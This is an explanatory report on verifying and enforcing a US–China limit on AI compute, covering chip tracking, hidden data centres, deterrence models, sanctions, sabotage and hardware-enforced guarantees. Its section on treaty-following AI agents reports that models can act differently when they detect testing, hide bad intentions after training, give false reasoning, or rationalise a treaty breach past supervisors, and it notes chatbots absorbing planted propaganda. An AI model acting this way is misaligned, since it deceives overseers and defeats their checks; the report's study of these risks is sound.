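Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries instead of buying chips, according to The Standard. Cloud providers can add up each customer's compute, but a customer could spread its work over several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore recommends that providers share information with one another.

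All these American measures let one country police its own exports. A treaty would need a system that both sides trusted, and China would be very unlikely to accept a program on its servers that sends data to Nvidia. The tracking data would probably have to go to a joint body, and Chinese chips would need to be tracked too.

### Finding hidden capacity

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began, but there would still be many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the facilities holding only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total.

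These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Epoch AI relied on public sources and searched only for the largest sites, and a government that joined an agreement would presumably declare most of its data centres. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million chips to a company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes.

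Satellites can find large data centres because the chips give off so much heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to recognise but could still break the rules:

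| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | A very large site, difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

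The number of innocent sites also grows as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Suppose ten sites are breaking the rules, and inspectors have a test that detects 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent sites. The test would correctly flag nine sites. It would also wrongly flag 99 if there were 1,000 sites in total, and about 2,000 if there were 20,000.

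This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other two tasks do. A lower threshold gives inspectors more to check in all three tasks, but it makes the chips harder to find only in the search for unknown sites. In a monitored data centre, inspectors already know where the chips are, and at a factory they can follow each one as it leaves.

The threshold will probably have to fall as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for training by a factor of three a year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in about two years. A violator might also connect several small sites over the internet and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart worried that this could be done with data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so they preferred tracking chips to searching for buildings. The draft agreement's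 limit of 16 H100-equivalents is less than 1/600 of the size that satellites reliably detect, so satellites could do almost nothing to enforce it.

The 10 MW figure is uncertain. It comes from one open-source study that included few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better by combining satellite images with electricity records, intercepted messages and informants. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government seriously tried to conceal them.

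### People who know

Employees can reveal violations that satellites cannot detect. An agreement could require each party to let staff report confidentially to the inspectors, protect them from punishment and perhaps pay them. Baker and colleagues regard such programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

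Suppose that each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87), compared with less than 10 per cent if only ten know. Large projects are therefore also vulnerable to whistleblowers, but a small site needs few staff, and its owner can choose them carefully.

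People also do not decide independently whether to report a violation, because the same fear of punishment deters them all. Thousands worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet it stayed largely hidden until Pasechnik defected. In a state like the Soviet Union, a whistleblower programme would need a way to get people and their families out, and the government would have to accept this when it signed the agreement. Inspectors could also routinely interview staff in private, so that meeting them would not mark anyone as an informer.

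## Retaliation for breaking an agreement on AI compute

If inspectors found a hidden data centre, the other parties could resume their own AI development, cut off the violator's supplies, impose sanctions or attack the site. A government thinking of cheating would consider how long it could benefit before the others retaliated, and whether retaliation would end the benefits.

### How much time the parties would have

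The repeated game described earlier gives the longest detection lag that an agreement can survive. Cheating does not pay if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where k is the lag, T is the payoff from cheating undetected, R from mutual compliance and P from mutual cheating. AI develops quickly, so months suit it better than years. Take δ = 0.98, T = 10, R = 3 and P = 1. The right-hand side is 7/9, or about 0.778. Since 0.98¹² is 0.785 and 0.98¹³ is 0.769, the agreement survives a lag of 12 months but not 13.

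These payoffs are only illustrative. Nobody has measured what a secret lead in AI is worth, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Discount factor per month | Longest lag if T = 10 | If T = 20 | If T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 0.98 | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 0.95 | 4 months | 2 months | Less than 1 month |

The lag also includes the time governments spend arguing about the evidence. NATO's foreign ministers took more than four years to endorse the American accusation that Russia had violated the INF Treaty.

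A forbidden training run could be over much sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten, who could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, list the limits that four proposals set on a single run. One is 10²⁴ FLOP, one is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷. At the speeds used earlier, hidden sites would reach them in the following times:

| Limit on a training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
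|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 years | 4 months |

Only the smaller site under the loosest limit would need more than 12 months. A looser limit gives inspectors more time, but it also lets everyone openly train much more powerful models.

Building the site adds some delay. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, without having to hide them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. By these figures, a government could build the site and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months. The condition is a little pessimistic here, because it assumes that cheating benefits the cheater from the first month,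 when the data centre would still be unfinished and useless. But a state that hid enough chips before the agreement began could skip most of the construction.

### If the lead lasts

So far the violator's payoff has dropped to P once the others respond. Suppose that it instead keeps a permanent lead worth W a month. W then replaces P in the condition:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − W).

With W = 2, the right-hand side is 7/8 and the longest lag falls from 12 months to six. With W = 2.5, the longest lag falls to three months. With W = 4, which is more than the 3 a month from continued compliance, the right-hand side is 7/6. Because δ^k can't exceed 1, the condition then fails at any δ, even if the others respond as soon as the lead exists, so they have to stop the project before it succeeds. A patient government would be especially tempted, because it would value the later years of the lead more.

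A temporary lead is less serious. If the violator keeps receiving T for six months after the others respond, the effect is the same as if they had detected the violation six months later. How well retaliation deters violations therefore depends heavily on how fast leads in AI disappear.

### Whether a lead would last

Leads in AI have been short so far. Recorded Future, a security company, estimated in 2025 that Chinese language models were about three to six months behind American ones. If a violator's lead lasted that long, parties that could survive a 12-month lag would have six to nine months to find the breach and respond.

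But companies usually earn money from a lead by selling access to their models, which helps their rivals catch up. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have kept close by using loopholes in export controls and by *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and favours tighter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Still, rivals could not distil a secret government project's model without access to its answers, which the project would not sell. Its researchers could also keep reading everyone else's published work. A secret lead might therefore last longer than the public record suggests.

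A lead could also grow. AI systems already help with AI research, and if a better system makes its owner's researchers much faster, a state that starts six months behind may fall further back.

Whether the others could catch up depends partly on what the agreement let them keep. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 but allow supervised development to continue. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. The other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

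That argument is weaker for a complete halt, because a hidden project could overtake open projects that had stopped. The other parties would still have their declared chips, and a million of those could do in one month what 100,000 hidden chips had done in ten. If the parties had dismantled their chips, as some critics of the draft agreement want, they could not catch up this way. Even with the chips, they might lack the violator's improved algorithms, and many of their researchers might have moved to other work.

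The violator might also suffer from what it built, and the earlier calculation of shared danger showed that this risk can deter a government even without punishment. If a permanent lead is worth 9 a month and a disaster is still worth −15, the government would be deterred only if it put the risk of disaster above one in four. In an online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant asked what would happen if both governments knew how to build a superintelligence and could run it in secret. Each would have to refuse to build one without being able to check on the other, which takes much more conviction than joining a deal they can verify.

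### What the other parties could do

The available responses differ in speed, cost and credibility:

| Response | Time until it hurts the violator | Cost to the state responding | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming AI development | Months | The danger it joined the agreement to avoid | High, unless it fears AI more than its rival |
| Ending access to rented chips | Days, if the law is ready | Lost rental income | Fairly high |
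| Stopping sales of chips and chip-making machines | Years | Lost sales, and possible retaliation | Fairly high |
| Broad trade sanctions | Weeks to months | Large losses at home | Low for long periods |
| Sabotage | Hours to months | Risk of war | Disputed |

A government can retaliate by resuming AI development without its allies' permission. But if it joined the agreement because it feared losing control of AI, racing would add to that danger. The more it fears losing control, the less its rival may believe its threat to resume. The government might still race if it thought the rival would otherwise control the first superintelligence.

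Broad sanctions can begin quickly but are hard to keep up. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent. About a month later, the two governments agreed to cut them. Voters might be more patient under a threat to national survival than in a trade dispute, but a violator would still have good reason to doubt that such penalties would last.

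### Chips and rented computing power

An embargo on chips works slowly because the violator keeps the chips it has. If chips last five years and a state has bought them at a steady rate, a fifth of its stock will wear out in the first year of an embargo. Cutting off new chip-making machines takes even longer to have an effect, though factories also depend on foreign suppliers for spare parts and servicing. By contrast, the owner of rented computing power can end a customer's access the same day.

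The United States has begun to treat access to rented chips as something it can withhold. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that will give these companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

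Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This matters for a treaty because it gives the United States legal authority over chips that are already abroad. The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

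As a treaty penalty, though, the rule would be too loose and too slow. By the arithmetic above, 750 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days, and the draft agreement would put any cluster larger than 16 under supervision. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, during which a customer renting 10,000 H100s could perform nearly eighty times the draft's limit. Providers also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which customers can easily disguise. The countries that host the data centres may help. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

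China's own chips weaken the threat further. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips there, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. A complete American cut-off would therefore have stopped about a third of China's supply by number of chips, though this doesn't account for how powerful each chip is.

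The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* argued in *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) that American controls had sped up China's move to self-reliance and would matter less and less. Huawei's executives are more cautious. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, concedes that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's best and that it cannot meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. A colleague acknowledged that Chinese factories still lack the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest circuits. Huawei plans to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

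The threat of a cut-off would probably be strongest in an agreement's first years and weaken as Chinese factories improved. Friedman argues more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that inspections can show whether a state is complying but give it no reason to keep complying when technology, leaders and relative power have changed.

China also has leverage, because American industry depends on Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. After China tightened its controls on these metals in October 2025, China and the United States each agreed to suspend some restrictions for a year.

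### When the supplier is already withholding chips

A supplier can threaten to withdraw only what it still provides, and the United States already refuses to sell China its best chips. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, The Straits Times reported. Threatening to stop those sales would therefore put little pressure on China.

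The controls also serve purposes unrelated to a treaty. The November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive. She had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). bdnews24's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) described the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down, and noted that Trump often threatens China over technology before he meets Xi. If Chinese leaders expect new restrictions whatever they do, the restrictions give them no reason to comply with an agreement.

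The United States could instead offer access as a reward. Suppose legal access to better chips is worth an extra 1 a month to China and ends once the others detect a breach. R rises to 4, and T rises to 11 because an undetected violator also keeps the access. The right-hand side of the condition becomes 7/10, and the longest lag rises from 12 months to 17.

The United States has already tried easing its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused with a separate review of each application. The rule limits Chinese sales of each product to half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States, and requires buyers to screen remote users. These conditions do not depend on how the Chinese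 government behaves, but a treaty could add one that does.

Chips are an awkward reward because a country that cheats keeps them. Access to rented chips would be safer, since the supplier can end it at once and can see how much computing each customer does. Washington could relax the November rule, which restricts such access, in return for inspections. But China might reasonably hesitate to depend on computers that a rival can switch off.

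Many Americans would oppose the exchange. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines to extend the American lead and give the country more time and leverage. A larger lead would strengthen the United States' position in negotiations. But the restrictions only help in a bargain if the United States is willing to lift some of them, and the longer they last, the more China invests in doing without American chips.

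### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is the only response in the table that could stop a secret project before it produced a lasting lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, by covert cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They argue that this deterrence already exists between the AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

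Suppose that sabotage stops a project with probability s and leaves the violator with P. Otherwise the violator gets the permanent lead W. Ignoring any gains before then, cheating does not pay if

s ≥ (W − R)/(W − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 4, a one in three chance of stopping the project is enough to deter a violation. With W = 10, the chance has to be about 78 per cent.

A little evidence suggests that sabotage could work. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a failed attack on one component of an AI data centre that would have shut down the whole site for months if it had succeeded. The account comes second-hand from the people who wrote a security report, and they did not name the site or the component. Even a successful attack of this kind would only delay a project, and the attacker might have to repeat it against a better-defended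 target.

Critics doubt that the threat is clear or believable enough to deter. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft agreement, argued in 2025 that the threat needs a definite line, drawn early enough to leave time to act. A compute limit could provide that line, since a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to define than a bid for dominance. Analysts at the research institute RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate if attacked. A state enforcing a compute agreement would instead threaten to strike first, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war it wanted to avoid.

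A state also has to know where a project is before it can sabotage it. Declared data centres would be the easiest targets, so the threat of sabotage could encourage governments to keep some chips off the register as insurance. That would undermine the inspections that the rest of the agreement depends on.

The lack of smaller penalties is another weakness. In the AI Futures scenario, each country can destroy the other's compute if it accepts the loss of its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that, short of that destruction, the plan has almost no procedures for deciding which uses of chips to allow or forbid. Neither government would give up all its data centres just because the other had trained one model slightly too large.

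### Smaller penalties and smaller promises

The parties could agree in advance on responses of different sizes. A schedule might run as follows:

- If a state files its register of chips late, it accepts extra inspections.
- If an operator cannot explain how it used some of its chips, it switches them off until it can.
- If inspectors find an undeclared cluster, the other parties suspend chip deliveries and rented access until the owner moves the chips to a monitored site.
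- If the state refuses, the others may resume training, up to the amount of compute that it used illegally.

The other parties would probably impose the early penalties, because they would lose little by doing so. But if each step in the schedule took a month, four steps would take up a third of the 12 months in the example. The parties would therefore need to be able to go straight to the last steps after a serious breach.

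Governments can also start with small promises. Suppose a limited agreement brings each side R = 1.5 a month, cheating on it brings T = 2, and P is still 1. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.5, and at δ = 0.98 the agreement can hold with a lag of up to 34 months. Governments could keep such an agreement while engineers finished the tools needed to verify a stricter one. They might begin by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, announcing large training runs or accepting a few visits.

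Promises with an end date are easier to make, because neither side has to trust the other for long. As its part of the 2025 exchange over rare earths, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Either government could bring back its restrictions if the other did, without dismantling or rebuilding anything.

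Small steps barely slow AI development, however, and the technology may advance faster than the negotiations. A government that plans to cheat later can also easily keep early promises that require little of it. To screen out such governments, the early steps would have to involve a sacrifice, such as moving a large share of each side's best chips to sites that the other could inspect.

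## Guarantors and built-in enforcement for an agreement on AI compute

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI compute, each might want a third party to guarantee the agreement. Few candidates have the interest, means and commitment to act against both countries.

### The Security Council

Both countries are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so each could veto sanctions or force in response to its own breach. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from Council votes on peaceful settlement.

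The Council could adopt the penalties in advance, with a snapback clause like the one in the Iran deal. But Russia and China kept the bodies that monitor the Iran sanctions from working, and a permanent member would do at least as much to protect itself. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking an agreement on atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto while the United States had the only atomic bombs.

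The Council could do more against other countries. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop a third state from building a forbidden data centre, they could vote for sanctions that bind every UN member, as they did after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. Russia, Britain and France would also have to let the resolution pass.

### An international agency

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect data centres and report what it found. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give such an agency other jobs too, including approving designs for security hardware, overseeing the factories that make it, and keeping a register of AI chips, data centres and chip plants. The IAEA's record suggests that an agency can do this kind of technical work reasonably well where states give it access.

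But an agency cannot coerce a great power. When IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration was false, the agency's board could do little more than report the matter to the Security Council. An AI agency would also face the veto in the Security Council, and it would probably get much of its money from the two countries it was supposed to police.

An agency could also hold assets. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. An AI agency could take custody of some of each side's chips, run them in a third country and cut off a violator's access. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $3.1 billion. If the chance of detection were 50%, the threat of losing them would deter a violation that gained a country up to $3.1 billion. A government might expect to gain much more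 than that from a lead in AI, and it would still have the chips it kept at home.

### The states that make chips

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more power over the supply of chips than any agency would. Japanese companies, for example, supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print the circuits. Together the four could stop new chips from reaching either side.

The four states would find it much easier to use this power against China than against the United States, which they all rely on for their defence. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of advanced chip-making machines after pressure from Washington, and China was the main target. Taiwan would risk losing its protector if it cut off American companies. China would therefore have little reason to regard these states as neutral. China also has some leverage over them, since Samsung and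 SK Hynix have large factories there.

Taiwan's disputed status is another obstacle to a formal promise, but inspectors could still work in its factories under a separate arrangement like the one for its nuclear facilities.

These states are better placed to certify chips than to punish countries. They could hold back shipments that lack the right papers, install security hardware before delivery, and let inspectors count every chip that leaves a factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could spread chip production so that no country or bloc could make advanced chips alone. A state that left the agreement would need years to replace its chips. But China and the United States are both trying to make more of their chips at home.

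### A wider coalition

The European Union, India, Brazil and others would have a strong interest in the agreement, since an AI disaster could harm them too and neither superpower's dominance would suit them all. Their main leverage is access to their markets. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that middle powers could admit only AI systems that meet agreed standards. A coalition could promise in advance to close its markets to a violator's AI services, which would cost the coalition less than a general embargo.

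This could help deter a government that valued its dealings with these countries, but it would not stop a training run already under way. Many members would also hesitate to punish a country that protected them or bought their exports.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that all the major powers would trust to enforce an agreement. They propose enforcing it through hardware attached to the chips instead.

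### How a chip could enforce a rule

In their report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues call the devices *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler computer called a *guarantee processor*. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them.

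Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 such chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, signs the count with a secret key and sends it to the others. Together they can certify that the run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. If someone tries to open an enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the key, so the processor can no longer sign reports. The mechanism could also blow fuses in the AI chip and make it useless.

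A guarantee processor can measure a computation but cannot determine how people will use the result. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the goal is to repair them or exploit them. A limit on compute suits the device better than a limit on use because it requires only counting.

### Checking compliance or enforcing it

The parties could use flexHEGs only to check compliance. Owners could then run whatever they liked, but a forbidden run or a refusal to provide reports would alert the other parties, who would have to respond themselves. Alternatively, the devices could enforce a set of rules, blocking any run above the limit.

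Rules enforced by guarantee processors in the chips would apply to smuggled chips too, and even a powerful state could not abandon the rules suddenly. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement gradually by making chips without these processors. Its rivals would have some time to react.

The danger is that one side might secretly find a way to unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. If the devices only checked compliance, the rival could resume training as soon as it detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relied on verification alone would probably be more stable. The exception would be if a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded, but they consider this implausible because it would have to happen within hours. A large data centre can perform 10²⁴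 FLOP in that time, but developers have already trained models with more, so one such run would hardly be decisive today.

They support their view with a simple model of a race between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, and losing is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both, also worth 0, with probability d. If the side that cheats first wins with probability w when there is no catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as

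U(1 − d)w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if w is below 0.74. Other values give quite different limits:

| Value of winning (U) | Limit on w if d = 0.05 | If d = 0.1 | If d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Every limit in the last row is below 0.5, so the agreement would fail even if cheating first brought no advantage and each side had an equal chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for U, but a government that expected to dominate the world economy might disagree.

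The assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe also makes the agreement look stronger. If losing were worth 0.5, the limit of 0.74 would fall to 0.61, because a failed attempt to win would be less bad.

### Reassuring the side that is behind

A country may fear that a rival could use its AI to become much stronger, even if nobody loses control of the AI. Aarne and Petrie describe how flexHEGs might help with this.

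A *balance-of-power guarantee* would keep either side from getting too far ahead. The chips could enforce equal caps on training. They could also let one country use another's best model privately, while preventing anyone from copying the model or removing its safeguards. More drastically, each side could receive the power to switch off much of the other's compute. Training caps are the easiest of these to build, but a country with more chips could still use its extra chips to run AI systems that search for better algorithms. The parties might therefore also need to cap the total number of chips, which they could do by tracking the supply.

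A *sovereignty guarantee* would let the leader keep its lead but forbid it to use AI in ways that threaten other states' security, especially by making their nuclear weapons ineffective. The ABM Treaty, which once limited missile defences, is a partial precedent. But a new technology could also make nuclear weapons ineffective, and inspectors would have to watch a country's entire research effort to rule that out.

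The United States would presumably prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee, because it would give up less. China would have reason to ask for a balance-of-power guarantee while it still had leverage. By the time a dangerous new technology appeared, the country that was behind might be too weak to insist on anything.

### Who would hold the keys

A flexHEG would accept new rules only if they carried the required digital signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign. Each could therefore veto a rule aimed at it, but the state least worried about AI could also block a rule that the others thought urgent. A group of smaller states might share one signature.

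Each version of the rules would expire after a set time, such as three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. A chip whose rules had expired would lock, or at best allow only small computations. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could then shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign the next version.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the signatories extend the old rules. If there were three signatories and an extension needed two signatures, any two states could refuse to sign until the third made concessions. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for a secret data centre.

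The chips could also need an operating licence that has to be renewed regularly. The parties could then disable chips that a government claimed to have lost by not renewing their licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue the licence, to prevent abuse. But a state that could issue licences would always renew those for its own chips, so this version could not coerce it. If all of these states had to approve each licence, the United States and China could each paralyse the other's AI industry by refusing.

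An outside key-holder could break the tie if each licence needed two of three signatures, from the United States, China and an international agency. China's chips would keep running as long as China and the agency signed, and would stop if the agency and the United States both refused. The agency would then have a means of coercion that no inspectorate has had. It would also be an obvious target for bribes, threats and hackers, and both countries would have to accept its power over them before the chips were made.

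### Existing chips and unfinished hardware

The rules would not bind the millions of existing AI chips that have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie want governments to list these chips from sales records, inspect them, and call some in to have the processor added. They would probably exempt gaming chips, because they expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice anyone who collects large numbers of them. If chips wear out as fast as assumed earlier, about half of the present stock would still work after two and a half years.

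*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers changes to software or firmware, the basic code that runs a device. An early version could use a modified network controller as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. This version would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

Petrie and colleagues said in 2025 that a highly secure version could take several years to develop, and progress since then has been limited. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals without designs that engineers could build. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that most hardware cannot yet be fully controlled from within the chip, although confidential computing already provides some of the functions.

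Nvidia's H100 can already count its own operations, and engineers could adapt those counters cheaply. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this option the weakest against a determined opponent. Nvidia designed the counters to help programmers find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

Petrie and colleagues hoped that American export rules would create a market for better hardware. The rules they cited required extra security at some foreign data centres, but the Trump administration dropped those requirements in May 2025. The Chip Security Act could revive some of the demand for such hardware.

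### AI agents that follow a treaty

A limit on compute would not stop a government from using a permitted AI system to attack another country's power grid. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building a treaty's rules into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an instruction required it to break a particular treaty.

Before acting, the agent would look up the relevant clauses and compare possible readings. If the text was unclear, it would consult agreed sources or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and decline to act if the risk was above an agreed level.

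The article argues that agents without such limits would make it harder for a state to prove its good faith. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it or tell a journalist, but an agent that cares only about its government's interests would probably do neither. It might also break the treaty without an order, and other states could not tell whether it had received one.

One technical objection is that an agent's account of its reasoning may be false. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify rules of customary law. The models described the correct method but did not follow it, relying instead on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups. Other researchers found that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and that training a model not to express bad intentions can teach it to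 hide them. A very capable agent might justify a breach so skilfully that its supervisors could not find the flaw. The article itself describes current agents as too unreliable for the scheme.

It is also unclear whether a state would be legally responsible if its AI agent broke the treaty. The International Law Commission, which drafts and codifies international law for the United Nations, has said that an act of a state must involve an action or omission by a human. The article argues that people deploy and instruct these agents, and that a state controls an agent by supplying its computing power. It recommends that the treaty explicitly hold each state responsible for its agents, which would also make it harder for a clever agent to conclude that the treaty bound only its government.

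The parties would have to protect the evidence that the agents use to interpret the treaty. The parties' later practice can affect what a treaty means, so a state might publish false accounts of that practice for its rival's agents to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI systems. In tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims at least a third of the time. The parties could restrict their agents to an authenticated archive, but each government would still want its agent to choose the most favourable reading it could defend.

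Each side would also need to know that the other was running the treaty-following agent and not an altered copy. Publishing the agent's instructions would not prove this. Secure chips might prove it by certifying which model had run, but the scheme would then depend on the same unfinished hardware that a compute limit would need.

### Whom the parties would still have to trust

With built-in enforcement, a government would rely less on its rival's promises and more on the people who design the chips, make them and hold the keys.

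A designer could leave a backdoor in the device. Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be public so that every party can examine them. Publication may not be enough, since many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened a published encryption standard. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor and install both in every device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

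A factory could also depart from an honest design. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to watch production and test a random sample, for example one finished device in a thousand. If a factory altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If it altered 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Secretly training a large model would take many altered chips, but a single one might be enough to steal a trained model.

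These risks are easier to manage than the risk that a rival will change its mind. Engineers from both sides can examine a design before anyone signs and test new devices every year, whereas nobody can inspect the intentions of a future government. But the hardware could only delay a country that makes its own chips or is willing to spend years breaking into the old ones. The other parties would still need inspectors to detect this in time and penalties to respond with.
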